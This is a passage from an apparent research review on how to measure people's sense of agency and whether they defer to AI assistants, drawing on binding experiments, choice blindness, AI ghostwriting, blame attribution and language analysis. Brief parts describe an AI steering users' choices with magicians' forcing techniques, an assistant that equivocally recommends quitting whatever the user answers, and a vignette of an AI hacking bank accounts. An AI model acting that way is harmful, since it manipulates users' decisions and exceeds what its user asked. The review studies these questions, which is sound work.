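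In another of their experiments, with 43 participants, the computer took over different parts of starting the inflation. Average ratings of control fell from 5.1 with no automation to 3.8 when the computer started the inflation by itself. Participants also took slightly fewer risks at the highest level of automation than at the intermediate levels, and Chen and Zhang conclude that the loss of felt control made them more cautious. This is doubtful because participants rated their control after they had finished with each balloon, so inflating it further may have made them feel more in control.

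Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, also used ratings without binding. Their 24 participants guided a robot arm towards objects with a joystick, while the robot calculated its own direct route. The system blended the two directions:

executed command = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × person's command

α set how much control the robot had over the arm's direction, from none at 0 to full control at 1. Even at 1, the arm moved only while the person was pushing the joystick. As α rose, the arm performed better, taking shorter routes, but participants agreed less with statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm".

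Collier and colleagues then let participants set α themselves with a dial. The average setting was at or close to 0.5 in about 54% of trials, around 1 in another 20%, and at 0 in only 5%. The dial started at 0.5, which probably influenced many of these choices. Even so, participants could have taken full control at any time and hardly ever did. People may accept feeling less in control because they want the help, so a low rating of control does not show that their reliance is unhealthy.

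Ratings have another weakness in experiments like these. Wen and colleagues point out that people who notice several different conditions tend to rate them differently, even if they feel equally in control in all of them. Berberian's participants almost certainly noticed that the computer was doing more of the work, and Chen and Zhang displayed a description of the condition before each trial. Some of the orderly decline in ratings may therefore reflect participants' understanding of the experiment rather than a change in how much control they felt.

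| Study | Task | What it measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berberian and colleagues | Steering round other aircraft | Time estimates and ratings | Estimates lengthened and ratings fell with more automation |
| Coyle | Clicking on targets | Time estimates | Binding survived mild help but not stronger help |
| Simulator study described by Wen and colleagues | Driving | Ratings | Less felt agency with steering assistance |
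| Vantrepotte and colleagues | Avoiding a cloud of dots | Time estimates | Without guidance, more binding when the computer chose |
| Collier and colleagues | Guiding a robot arm | Ratings | Less felt agency with more robot control |
| Chen and Zhang | Inflating a balloon | Ratings | Less felt agency with more automation, more with better warnings |

Studies that used ratings mostly found that people feel less in control when a machine does more, with exceptions when the machine improves their performance. Results from studies that used time estimates are less consistent, which raises the question of what the estimates measure.

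### Whether binding measures agency

If binding measured the sense of agency, people with stronger binding should report feeling more in control. Dewey and Knoblich (2014) tested this with 78 people in Budapest in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?* Participants pressed a key, heard a tone 200, 400 or 1,200 ms later, and then held down the space bar for as long as the gap had seemed to last. In the comparison condition, the computer played two tones and participants reproduced the gap between them in the same way.

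The group as a whole showed clear binding, but individuals' binding scores barely correlated with how confident they were that their keypresses had produced the tones. The correlations for the three gaps were 0.17, 0.08 and 0.13, none statistically significant. Binding was also unrelated to locus of control, with correlations between −0.08 and −0.16. It did not correlate significantly with sensory attenuation either. Sensory attenuation is another indirect measure of agency, based on the finding that people hear tones they caused as quieter than identical tones they didn't cause.

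Dewey and Knoblich caution that the link between keypress and tone may have been so obvious that participants rated their confidence without relying much on the processes that produce binding. They chose the sample size to detect correlations of 0.3 or more, so a weaker relationship could exist. They also used interval estimation, and the clock method might have given a different answer.

Dewey and Knoblich's result is compatible with the correlation of −0.84 in the autopilot experiment. Berberian and colleagues compared each person with themselves at different levels of automation, while Dewey and Knoblich compared people with one another. Everyone's binding and ratings could fall together as a machine took over, even if people with strong binding did not generally give high ratings. To find out which of a thousand users feel least in control, a researcher would need a measure that distinguishes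 between people, and binding seems to be a poor one.

Binding and reported agency also do not always match when two agents act together. Dewey and Knoblich describe an experiment by Obhi and Hall in which one person started a movement and another was passively moved along with them. Both showed binding, but only the person who started the movement reported a sense of agency. Limerick and colleagues describe a related study in which participants shared a task with a hidden partner and learned after each trial who had caused the tone. With a human partner, participants showed binding whether or not they had caused the tone. With a computer partner, they showed none, even when they knew they had caused it. In that setting, a researcher could infer from weak binding that the partner was a computer, but not who had acted.

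Many critics think that binding reflects a belief about cause and effect. *To Bind or Not to Bind* describes work by Marc Buehner, who found that people perceive an event as occurring earlier when they understand what causes it, including when the cause is mechanical. On this view, binding between a person's action and its effect is one case of a general tendency to perceive causes and effects as closer together in time than they are. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* cites research by Kirsch and colleagues, among others, as evidence that binding still occurs when experimenters control for intention.

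Kong and colleagues tested the role of intention directly in an experiment they published in 2024 and reanalysed in 2026. In virtual reality, participants switched on a light bulb by pressing a button, or an experimenter pushed their finger onto the button. In a third condition, an unlit bulb appeared and lit up without anyone pressing anything. The researchers gave participants a cue so that the first event was similarly predictable in all three conditions. Participants showed binding in both button conditions compared with the third, but no more when they pressed voluntarily than when their finger was pushed. If this result is general, researchers cannot use binding to tell whether someone chose to act or had their finger pushed, let alone whether they formed their own judgement or adopted an assistant's.

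Tanaka (2024), in *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling*, offers an account of how beliefs about causes could produce the effect. In this model, people have only a noisy sense of when the press and the tone occurred. If they take the press to have caused the tone, they correct both times to bring the gap closer to the one they expect. The press shifts by:

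shift = (noise in press)² / total variance × (sensed gap − expected gap)

The tone shifts the other way, in proportion to its own noise. Total variance is the sum of the squares of the noise in the press, the noise in the tone and the uncertainty about the expected gap.

Suppose the noise is 60 ms for each event and the person expects effects to be immediate, with an uncertainty of 10 ms. Total variance is 3,600 + 3,600 + 100 = 7,300. For a sensed gap of 250 ms, each event shifts by about 123 ms, and the gap almost vanishes. That is far more than the 43 ms that people typically show for a button. But in the model, people can treat the events as connected on some trials and not on others, and they correct the times only when the events seem connected. Someone who treated them as connected on about one trial in six would show average binding of roughly 43 ms. The calculation has no term for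 wanting or deciding to press the key.

Tanaka fitted 12 models to the responses of 76 people who did the clock task online. Versions of the causal-inference model fitted best for 56 of them. For another 15, the best model was one in which people sometimes reported the wrong event, such as giving the time of the tone when asked for the time of the press. In the pooled data, the estimated rate of such mistakes was about 4%. With a gap of 250 ms, even this low rate would shift the average reported time of each event by 10 ms towards the other and create 20 ms of apparent binding, nearly half of what Coyle observed with a button. The autopilot experiment used interval estimation, in which people do not time the two events separately, so this mistake would not affect it.

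Researchers who still use binding have some good replies. Braun and colleagues note that studies have commonly found binding for voluntary movements but not for involuntary or passive ones, and that some evidence suggests it is stronger for people's own actions than for actions they watch. *Cue integration and the perception of action in intentional binding* describes it as objective and replicable, with considerable advantages over verbal reports. Participants have little idea which way their estimates should move, so they are less likely to give the answer the experimenter wants. *Beyond the "urge to move"* adds that binding is sometimes related to explicit judgements of control.

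The evidence from involuntary movements is probably the best of these, but it is open to dispute. A brain stimulator that makes a finger twitch removes the intention, but Tanaka points out that it is unclear whether the stimulation also affected attention, the movement itself or participants' beliefs about causes. Kong and colleagues avoided brain stimulation in their experiment and found no difference. An objective measure can also be free of bias in what people say and still measure something other than control.

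A more modest defence is that believing one caused something is part of feeling in control, so measuring that belief is still informative. This seems reasonable for a pilot who is unsure whether the autopilot or their own stick input moved the aircraft. The defence is much weaker for deference, because someone who says "it told me to leave, so I did" disclaims the decision but not its effects.

### From a keypress to a career decision

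Binding would be hard to apply to a decision that someone has discussed with an assistant for days, even if its critics and defenders settled their dispute. Limerick and colleagues, who recommend binding for research on computer use, acknowledge that it suits tasks lasting less than a second and may be less useful for longer ones. Wen and colleagues think it unsuitable even for driving. The measure is noisy, so researchers need many trials to compare averages. They must also put a delay between action and effect, which would disturb the driver, and interrupt the task to ask for an estimate.

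Time estimates are less suited to studying a career decision than to studying driving. Participants in the study by Vantrepotte and colleagues completed 432 trials, but a person quits a given job once. The experimenter must also know exactly when the action and its effect occurred. For someone who leaves a job after a week of conversations with an assistant, the action could be making up their mind, telling a friend or sending the letter. The effects arrive over months, and some, such as sleeping better, have no exact time. If the person later said that it had all seemed to happen quickly, that would be a memory of a busy period rather than a perception of an interval.

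Researchers could study part of such a decision in the laboratory by asking people to discuss a choice with an assistant, press a button to submit it and then estimate the delay before a confirmation tone. In the autopilot experiment, estimates changed when the computer chose the heading and the person did everything else, which gives some reason to expect an effect. But Kong predicts that AI suggestions will lower agency over decisions and leave measures of outcomes unchanged, which gives a reason to expect none. A fair test would include a passive baseline and let participants reject the advice. Even then, the estimate would concern only the second or so after the button press. Someone who adopted the assistant's recommendation on Tuesday and submitted it on Friday might by then feel that it had been their own idea, and show as much binding as someone who had never consulted the assistant.

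Brain recordings would avoid the interruptions. Wen and colleagues describe changes in electrical activity at the scalp that accompany a sense of agency during continuous movement. But other mental processes, including attention, can produce the same changes, and few people will agree to wear electrodes during conversations about their careers.

The robot-arm study suggests a different approach. Collier and colleagues compared the direction in which the person pushed the joystick with the direction in which the arm moved, and found that larger disagreements tended to go with lower ratings of agency. For a career decision, researchers could record which way people lean before they consult an assistant and compare that with what they do afterwards. A large difference would not prove deference, since the assistant might have given them a good reason to change their mind. But this comparison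 would concern the decision itself and would not depend on people's estimates of time.

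## When felt control, claimed authorship and actual influence differ

People's time estimates and their own judgements of control can disagree within a single experiment. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, found this when people instructed a computer to act for them. They used time estimates to measure intentional binding, whose link to agency is disputed, and in the second of two experiments they also asked participants what they thought they had caused.

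### Telling a computer what to do

Thirty-six people took part in the first experiment online. On each trial they pressed a key and heard a beep. A synthetic voice then named a direction, and a square on the screen moved that way. They then estimated the length of one of the three gaps between these events. In half the trials they pressed an arrow key, and the voice named the direction they had chosen. In the other half they pressed the space bar, and the computer picked a direction at random.

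The researchers excluded one person whose estimates were nearly all very low. The other 35 participants underestimated the gap between keypress and beep, the usual sign of binding (p < 0.001, meaning a result this extreme would be very unlikely if there were no real effect). They showed no significant bias in estimating the gap between the beep and the voice (p = 0.33), and they overestimated the gap between the voice and the movement (p = 0.005). Whether participants had chosen the direction had no significant effect on their estimates (p = 0.87).

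In the second experiment, the researchers turned the task into a simple game and tested 50 new participants. A character moved left or right to gain or lose ten points, and the voice responded directly to the keypress. The 47 people in the analysis underestimated the gap between keypress and voice by about 42 ms (p = 0.006). They overestimated the gap between voice and movement by about 31 ms, but this was not quite significant (p = 0.059). People therefore showed binding for the computer's first action but not for the final outcome, and again it made no difference who had chosen the direction.

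After every 18 trials, participants rated how much they had caused the character to move, from 0 ("I did not cause the movement") to 4 ("It was me who caused the movement"). They mostly rated themselves as in control when they had chosen the direction and as not in control when the computer had chosen it.

Didion and colleagues conclude that people judge that they caused an outcome when the outcome is meaningful and their instruction is specific. The experiment supports the claim about specific instructions. It did not test whether meaning matters, because every trial in the game was worth points and the researchers had not asked for judgements in the first experiment.

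The time estimates are also harder to interpret than they look. Longer gaps tend to produce larger underestimates, so the researchers corrected for length with a regression and analysed what was left over. These leftovers normally average zero across all trials. With only two gaps in the game, if one came out too short, the other more or less had to come out too long. The result shows that the first gap felt short compared with the second, but not that either felt shorter or longer than it really was. (Didion and colleagues say that the uncorrected estimates in the first experiment followed a similar pattern.)

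People's answers to a direct question tracked who had chosen the direction, but their time estimates did not, and this is the more useful result for detecting deference. However, participants knew which key they had pressed and could hear whether the voice agreed with it. People may be much worse at judging their own part in a decision when the influence on them is hidden.

### Choices that a magician has steered

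Magicians have long relied on people's failure to notice such influence. In forcing, a magician controls a spectator's choice, or what follows from it, while the spectator believes the choice is free. *Would you be impressed*, an article on applying magic to chatbot conversations, gives the example of a magician who wants to keep only the red cards and asks, "Which color is safe: red or black?" The magician discards the black cards whatever the answer, taking "safe" to mean safe from being discarded if the spectator says red, and safe from being picked if the spectator says black.

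Magicians call this kind of force equivoque. Toida cites experiments in which people still reported a sense of choice, freedom and agency after experiencing it. *Would you be impressed* adds that people still believe they chose freely even after several repetitions of the same trick.

A chat assistant could do something similar without anyone intending it. Suppose someone is thinking of quitting their job, and the assistant asks whether growth or security matters more to them. If they say growth, it recommends leaving for a more ambitious company. If they say security, it recommends leaving because their employer looks unstable. The person could sincerely tell a friend that the assistant only helped them work out what they cared about, even though it would have recommended leaving whichever answer they gave.

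In equivoque the spectator's answer makes no difference to the outcome. Other forces change the choice itself. In the position force, which Toida also describes, the magician lays out several cards and places one where the spectator is more likely to take it, perhaps because it is easier to reach. By 1894 the psychologist Alfred Binet had observed that most people offered three objects side by side take the middle one, according to *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions*. *Choosing in Freedom or Forced to Choose?* describes a visual force, where the magician riffles through the deck and asks the spectator to take a mental picture of one card. Magicians can strongly affect which card people pick by controlling how long each is visible, and *A framework for using magic to study the mind* reports that this works even on people who are unaware of it.

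None of these spectators defers to the magician, since they do not know that the magician wants them to pick a particular card. Forcing therefore shows that "I decided" is poor evidence of freedom from influence, but it does not show that people hide their deference. Toida describes a 2026 experiment closer to the use of chat assistants, in which Wen, Cao and colleagues (not the Wen who studied driving) had an AI steer conversations towards a target fixed in advance. The AI used techniques borrowed from forcing, such as narrowing the options through questions. Participants still reported fairly high agency. They may not have noticed the steering, or they may have noticed it and felt free to go along with it.

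### Choices that an experimenter has swapped

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked them to pick the face they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants pointed out the swap on only 13% of these trials, as Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues recount in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025). On most of the others they gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

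Johansson and Hall's group called this choice blindness, and it seems to be strong evidence that people can sincerely say "I decided" about a decision that someone else made. Other researchers found similar detection rates during the task, but more detection when they asked afterwards. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 32 people in Singapore did a computerised version and reported 16.9% of 160 swaps at the time. Another 12 people mentioned the swaps only when asked afterwards about any problems, bringing the total who had noticed something to 24 of the 32. The adolescents in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* detected about 10% of swaps at the time and 55% to 58% when asked later.

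Grassi and colleagues tested whether people notice swaps and keep quiet. Participants chose between two pictures on a computer. On 8 of 30 trials, the computer then showed them the picture they had not chosen. Afterwards the researchers explained the swaps and asked participants to pick out the pairs involved.

| | Colour photographs (41 people) | Black-and-white faces (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
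| Swaps reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Unreported swaps identified afterwards | 83% (115 of 138) | 29% (20 of 68) |

Combining the two experiments, Grassi and colleagues estimate that participants noticed 65.5% of the swaps they did not report. Their pupils also widened when they saw a wrong picture, including on trials where they said nothing, which suggests they were surprised.

The combined figure owes a lot to the colour photographs. With faces, which Johansson and Hall used, participants failed to identify most of the unreported swaps. Still, faces are hard to remember, and participants later identified only 53% of the face swaps that they had reported aloud. They also wrongly picked out about 9% of the pairs that nobody had swapped. If they remembered silently noticed swaps as well as reported ones, and guessed at that 9% rate about the rest, the share they had noticed would be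 roughly:

(29% − 9%) / (53% − 9%) ≈ 45%

This is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that people really do miss many swaps and that researchers have probably overstated how many.

Ten participants never mentioned a swap during the photograph experiment. Nine of them later said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight of the ten said they had made up reasons for a picture they had not chosen. People can evidently explain a choice in the first person while knowing that it was not theirs. Someone who tells their manager "I decided it was time to go" may be doing the same thing out of politeness.

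Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not fully apply to experiments with sleight of hand, where participants have little reason to suspect a trick. They also found that people reported swaps more often when they were confident in their original choice. Some of those who did not report a swap had been close to indifferent and seem to have changed their minds. Someone torn about leaving a job is in a similar position, and may accept an assistant's answer and then come to prefer it.

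### Whose name goes on the text

People who publish AI-written text can have a fairly accurate sense of who wrote it and still put their own name to it. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), Draxler, Werner and colleagues asked 30 people to produce four postcards from New York. Participants wrote one themselves, edited up to 30 words of an AI draft for another, chose a third from three AI versions and were simply given the fourth. They uploaded each one to a website with a blank author field.

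Participants felt that the three AI-generated postcards belonged much more to the AI than the one they had written did. But for each of the three, only six or seven people named the AI as an author. Most of the rest put their own name.

In a second study, 96 people received a finished postcard and picked its author from a menu that included the AI and themselves. This time 71 named the AI. Draxler and colleagues point out that the menu reminded people they could credit the AI, which probably explains much of the difference. The change of participants and the timing, in December 2022 just after ChatGPT came out, may also have contributed. Making a remark to a friend is more like filling in the blank field than choosing from the menu, so researchers who rely on unprompted mentions of AI would probably miss many cases.

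Even with the menu, people's feelings about who owned the text correlated only weakly (0.24) with whom they named, so a researcher could not confidently infer one from the other.

The same 96 people also received a postcard supposedly written by a human ghostwriter called Sasha, and 79 of them credited a human writer. Draxler and colleagues conclude that people credit AI significantly less often than humans. However, they report a statistic of 31.92 from a test that compares paired answers, and counts of 71 and 79 could give at most 8. The difference may be real, but their test does not establish it. *AnchoredAI* (2025) cites separate research in which people writing with an AI consistently gave it less credit than human collaborators.

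People who put their own name on an AI-written postcard were not necessarily lying. Several described the AI as a tool, and 17 of the 30 in the first study thought labelling AI text should not be compulsory. People sign printed birthday cards without claiming to have written the verse. Similarly, "I wrote to my boss" may mean only that the speaker sent the message and stands by it.

The feeling of ownership can become less accurate when people put more work into asking. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) links longer prompts to a stronger feeling of ownership. If the same is true of advice, someone who types a long account of their working life before asking whether to quit may feel more ownership of the answer than someone who asks in one line, even if both simply adopt it.

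### Forgetting whose idea it was

Draxler and colleagues asked about authorship right after the task, but people usually explain their decisions later, when memory can mislead them. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), Zindulka, Goller and colleagues had 184 people think up solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and then write a sentence about each idea. A chatbot supplied half the ideas and half the sentences. About a week later, participants saw the sentences again and had to say whether each idea and each sentence was their own or came with help from the AI.

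When they had done both steps alone, they were right about the source of the idea 92% of the time. When the idea had come from the AI but they had written the sentence themselves, they were right only 38% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Turning these figures into the share of ideas that people claimed as their own shows what was going on:

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Participants called the idea their own |
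|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92% |
| AI | Person | 62% |
| Person | AI | 64% |
| AI | AI | 21% |

Who had written the sentence affected people's answers about as much as who had come up with the idea. People saw only the sentence in the second session, so they probably used it as a clue.

Something similar may happen to a person who takes an assistant's recommendation to quit their job and then spends a month explaining it to friends in their own words. They may come to say "I decided it was time to go" and believe it. The effect is probably weaker for important decisions than in the study. Each participant worked through 40 ideas about problems that mostly did not affect them, and people are more likely to remember where the idea of quitting their job came from.

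Participants also made the opposite mistake. When the AI had written the sentence, they credited it with 36% of the ideas they had come up with alone. Someone who decides to resign and then has an assistant draft the letter could later give the assistant too much credit for the decision. Participants also overestimated how accurately they attributed ideas, by about 12 percentage points. Their accounts of how they used the AI would have been unreliable, like those of the people who underestimated how often they asked an AI to decide.

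### Naming the AI to shed blame

People sometimes have a motive to overstate an AI's role in a decision, at least when the outcome is bad. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), participants at a German university could delegate a task to an agent, and others then raised or cut their pay depending on what had happened. Participants whose machine agent caused a bad outcome received more than those who caused one themselves, but delegating to a human brought no such benefit. Similar proportions delegated to machines and to humans, so avoiding blame was probably not their main reason for delegating. Still, anyone who knows that people judge machine failures less harshly has a reason to mention the machine.

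Advisers seem to attract blame differently from agents. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports an experiment in which people judged how responsibility for a decision was split between the decision-maker and an adviser. When someone had followed selfish advice, participants assigned slightly less responsibility to an AI adviser than to a human one, averaging 35.7 and 37.8 respectively. The gap was similar for unselfish advice. This two-point difference has little practical importance because individual answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 26. "The AI advised me to" is a weaker excuse than "the AI did it", perhaps because an adviser of either kind leaves the final step to the person.

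People may still believe the excuse themselves. Participants in *Following wrong suggestions* (2019) blamed themselves less after following a computer's wrong suggestion than after following a person's. The researchers call the work preliminary and found no significant difference in other negative emotions that might accompany a sense of responsibility.

Blaming an AI can also be fair. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On average, they gave the AI a blame score of 78 and the user 45. This seems reasonable, because the user had asked for something harmless and the AI had chosen the method. If the user said "the AI decided to do that", the statement would be accurate.

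Self-serving bias would tempt people to blame the AI for a bad decision whether or not it had influenced them. *Users taking the blame?* summarises research that found users showed this bias by blaming technology when things went wrong. The bias seems to persist even when people can tell what caused the failure. In *Blaming luck, claiming skill*, an experiment on movement without any AI, participants still showed it although they could generally identify the source of an error.

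Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, reports the same pattern among students who consulted ChatGPT on reasoning problems, but the paper's figures cannot all be correct. In the group with ordinary ChatGPT support, the AI was wrong on 33.7% of trials and students accepted 62.4% of its wrong answers, so they followed wrong advice on about 21% of all trials. Their final answers matched the AI's on 59% of trials, so they followed correct advice on about 38%. They could also have been right on at most the 13% of trials where they rejected a wrong answer. Their accuracy could therefore be at most about 51%, but Ren reports 72.4%.

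Better evidence would come from asking people to say who made a decision, both before and after they know how it turned out. If someone says "I decided to leave" in March and "ChatGPT told me to leave" in June, after a bad spell of unemployment, the facts of the decision have not changed.

People also name an AI out of honesty. Some participants in Draxler and colleagues' research wanted to credit it because they thought readers had a right to know, and one said that hiding its role "feels a bit like cheating". When people edited the AI's draft, everyone who named the AI also credited themselves or another human. Zindulka and colleagues note that some academic journals require authors to disclose AI assistance. A measure that treated every mention of AI as a sign of deference would flag people for following such rules and miss anyone who left their AI use undisclosed.

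### Which combination each study illustrates

These studies cover all four combinations of what people say and what happened, but most examine only approximations of deference. Many concern who wrote a text or caused an event, rather than whose judgement someone adopted.

| What the person says | What happened | Closest examples |
|---|---|---|
| "I decided" | They decided | Players who chose the character's direction and judged that they had caused the movement (Didion and colleagues) |
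| "I decided" | Someone or something else decided or steered them | Forcing; unnoticed swaps in choice blindness; people who signed AI postcards (Draxler and colleagues); people who claimed AI ideas a week later (Zindulka and colleagues) |
| "The AI decided" | The AI decided | Players who said they had not caused a movement the computer chose; people who named the AI from a menu; observers who blamed the AI for the hacking |
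| "The AI decided" | They decided | People who credited the AI with their own ideas (Zindulka and colleagues) |

The experiments on blame show why someone might falsely say "the AI decided", but they do not belong in the last row because the delegators really had handed over the task and the people who took advice had received it. A direct test would need people who recorded a firm decision before consulting an assistant and then had a reason to blame it.

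The second row has the most examples, but missed cases may not be the most common error in ordinary life, because the experimenters decided how many cards to force, photographs to swap and postcards to generate. How often people say "I decided" after adopting an assistant's judgement depends on how often they adopt one, which none of these experiments measured.

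## Counting who decides in a sentence

Agency attribution is whom a speaker presents as having decided, acted or caused something. Researchers would need to measure it in ordinary sentences to find out how often people present an AI as having decided for them. Hand coders can do part of this with the origin and pawn scales, but they can't code years of messages from thousands of people. The main automatic tools come from research on other subjects, such as personality and film characters, so researchers would have to adapt them.

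### From sentences to a score

Suppose someone lets a researcher read a year of their messages to friends. The researcher could build an indicator in four steps:

1. Find the statements in which the person reports a decision about their own life or work.
2. Work out whom each statement presents as the decider: the speaker, an AI, the two together, someone else or nobody.
3. Turn the labels into a score, such as the share of statements that present the speaker as the decider.
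4. Calculate the score for each month and compare it with the same person's earlier months.

The first step, finding sentences that report a decision the speaker made, is hard to do by keyword. A search for "decide" and "choose" would return "I can't decide" and "my sister decided to move", neither of which reports such a decision. It would also miss "Claude said to leave, so I did", which contains no verb of deciding.

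The second step depends on both grammar and meaning, as four short examples show.

| Sentence | "I" as a share of words | Grammar | Decider presented |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I asked Claude and decided to leave" | 1 in 7 | "I" is the subject of "asked" and, by implication, of "decided" | The speaker |
| "Claude said to leave, so I did" | 1 in 7 | "Claude" is the subject of "said", and "I" of "did" | Claude |
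| "We decided" | 0 in 2 | "We" is the subject of "decided" | The speaker and someone else |
| "It was decided" | 0 in 3 | Passive, with no decider named | Nobody |

In the third example, "we" could mean the speaker and Claude, the speaker and their partner, or a whole company, and only the surrounding messages can show which. The fourth could be a manager announcing their own decision or an employee avoiding mentioning the AI.

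The scoring rule can matter as much as the sentences. If the researcher counts only the first example as presenting the speaker as the decider, the score is 1 in 4, or 25%. If they also count "we decided" and drop the statement that names nobody, the score is 2 in 3, or 67%. It would be safer to report each category separately, because a single score could fall when someone moves from "I decided" to "Claude decided" or when they start writing more formally and use "it was decided".

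These labels describe only how the speaker presents the decision, not how they made it.

### Counting pronouns

The simplest automatic method counts words without first searching for decisions. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) sorts words into categories, such as first-person pronouns and tentative words, and reports each category as a percentage of the text. It is the most widely used language-analysis software in psychology, according to Körner, Overbeck and colleagues (2024) in *The language of power*.

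Counting "I" gives the first two examples in the table the same score, although one presents the speaker as the decider and the other presents Claude as the decider. Adjusting the count can't fix this, because the examples differ in which verbs "I" is the subject of.

How often people say "I" also varies with their social status. Across five studies, *Pronoun Use Reflects Standings in Social Hierarchies* (Kacewicz, Pennebaker and colleagues, 2014) found that higher-ranking people in small groups used language more focused on others, while lower-ranking people focused more on themselves. According to The American Scholar's *The Powerless I*, high-status speakers said "I", "my" and "me" less and "we" and "you" more. This held in both speech and writing, whether the status difference already existed or the researchers had created it.

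A promotion could therefore lower someone's "I" count without any change in how they make decisions. If someone came to see an assistant as their superior, and wrote to it as people write to superiors, they would say "I" more often. A researcher who treated "I" as a sign of independence would wrongly conclude that this person was deferring less. Kacewicz and colleagues studied people communicating with other people, so this may not happen with a chatbot, but their findings are a good reason not to assume that more "I" means more control.

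Status is also different from feeling powerful. Körner and colleagues asked 200 German speakers to describe themselves in up to five sentences and complete a questionnaire on their sense of power, including how able they felt to make decisions in their relationships with others. Use of "I" words had a correlation of 0.08 with sense of power, so it accounted for less than 1% of the variation. Tentative words such as "maybe" had a somewhat stronger correlation, at −0.17, but someone who uses them may be honestly describing a difficult decision. People may also use "I" differently when describing themselves to a researcher than when explaining a decision to a friend.

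Hunter and Grant, in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient, and effective for the analysis of large online datasets?*, find that almost all direct evaluations of the LIWC software come from the people who created it or promote it. A researcher who wanted to use it to detect deference would have to test it for that purpose.

### Finding the subject and the role

A parser, software that works out the grammar of a sentence, can separate "I decided" from "it told me". Rouhizadeh, Ungar and colleagues (2016) showed how much this distinction can matter in *Using Syntactic and Semantic Context to Explore Psychodemographic Differences in Self-reference*, which analysed 15.4 million status updates from 74,867 Facebook users and recorded whether "I" or "me" was the subject or object of a verb and what kind of verb it was.

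Total counts of first-person pronouns would have missed two differences in how people used "I" as a subject. Younger people used first-person pronouns more overall, but older people were more likely to use "I" as the subject of verbs such as "thank" and "celebrate". Women used the pronouns more than men, but used "I" less as the subject of verbs such as "kick" and "smash".

Rouhizadeh and colleagues also tried to predict users' gender from their pronouns. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen member of one group above a randomly chosen member of the other. Random guessing scores 0.5. The simple count scored 0.51, adding grammatical position raised this to 0.59, and adding the type of verb and its emotional tone raised it to 0.70. Gender is very different from deference, but the result suggests that most of the information in a pronoun comes from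 the words around it.

The grammatical subject is still not always the one who acts. Claude is the persuader in both "Claude persuaded me to leave" and "I was persuaded to leave by Claude", but is the subject of only the first. Semantic role labelling identifies who did what to whom, so it would label Claude as the persuader in both. It cannot find a decider in "it was decided", because the sentence does not mention one. In "Claude said to leave, so I did", it should label Claude as the speaker and "I" as the one who acted. The researcher would still need a rule that following an instruction counts as presenting whoever gave it as the decider.

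Parsers also have to handle sentences with no stated subject. *Prosody, priming and particular constructions* (2014) reports that English speakers leave out "I" in coordinated clauses, as in "I asked Claude and decided to leave", and otherwise only at the start of a stretch of speech, as in "Decided to leave". A parser can take the subject from the earlier "I" in the first case, but the second has no earlier "I", so the researcher has to assume that the speaker means themselves.

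### Verbs that imply control

Verbs also suggest how much control someone had. Sap, Prasetio and colleagues (2017), in *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films*, point out that a person who "accepts" things seems a more passive decision-maker than one who "assesses" them. The same contrast would help detect deference, since "I accepted Claude's suggestion" and "I assessed Claude's suggestion" have the same grammar but describe quite different behaviour.

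Sap and colleagues had three online workers rate each of 2,000 verbs for whether it implies high, moderate or low agency in the person doing it. The workers saw placeholders instead of names, as in "X rescued Y", so that names would not influence them. They also rated 1,700 verbs for power, meaning which party has authority over the other. For example, someone who "implores" a tribunal has less power than the tribunal. A text is scored by using a parser to find the verbs that each person is the agent of and a program to look up their ratings.

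The raters did not agree very closely. Pairs of them gave the same agency rating 51% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.27. Sap and colleagues note that agreement rises to 94% if "moderate" counts as agreeing with either of the other ratings, so one rater seldom chose "high" when the other chose "low". But 78% of the verbs were labelled high agency and only 11% low, so even two people labelling verbs at random in those proportions would avoid opposite ratings about 83% of the time.

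The large share of high-agency verbs is a problem for detecting deference, because people can take many actions to carry out someone else's decision. A person who printed, signed and delivered a resignation letter that an assistant told them to write would probably score as highly agentic. In Kong's terms, the score would reflect their agency over the actions, not over the decision.

A fixed rating for each verb also ignores context. "I accepted the job offer" describes a decision, while "I accepted the court's ruling" usually does not. *Contextual Affective Analysis* (2019) re-examined ratings of how positively verbs portray people. Raters' agreement on how a verb portrays its subject rose from 0.28 to 0.40 when the researchers compared only ratings of the same sentence.

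Park, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia*, extended this test to agency. They collected ratings for 300 common English verbs, each in three contexts, and found that a single label per verb was wrong for about 31% of the contexts. They then trained a classifier to label verbs in context. For agency in English, it scored 0.48 on macro F1, which averages performance across the three labels and runs from 0 to 1. Random guessing would score about 0.33 at best. Adding training data from Spanish and Russian raised the score only to 0.50.

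Parsing mistakes cause further errors. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* (2020) applied the agency ratings to newspaper descriptions of LGBTQ people and checked a sample by hand. It found no case where the method gave a low-agency label to someone portrayed as in control, but several where it wrongly gave a high one. In one, the subject of "violate" included the word "homosexual", which described relationships rather than people. A program could make the same mistake with "My Claude conversations settled it" and credit Claude with the decision.

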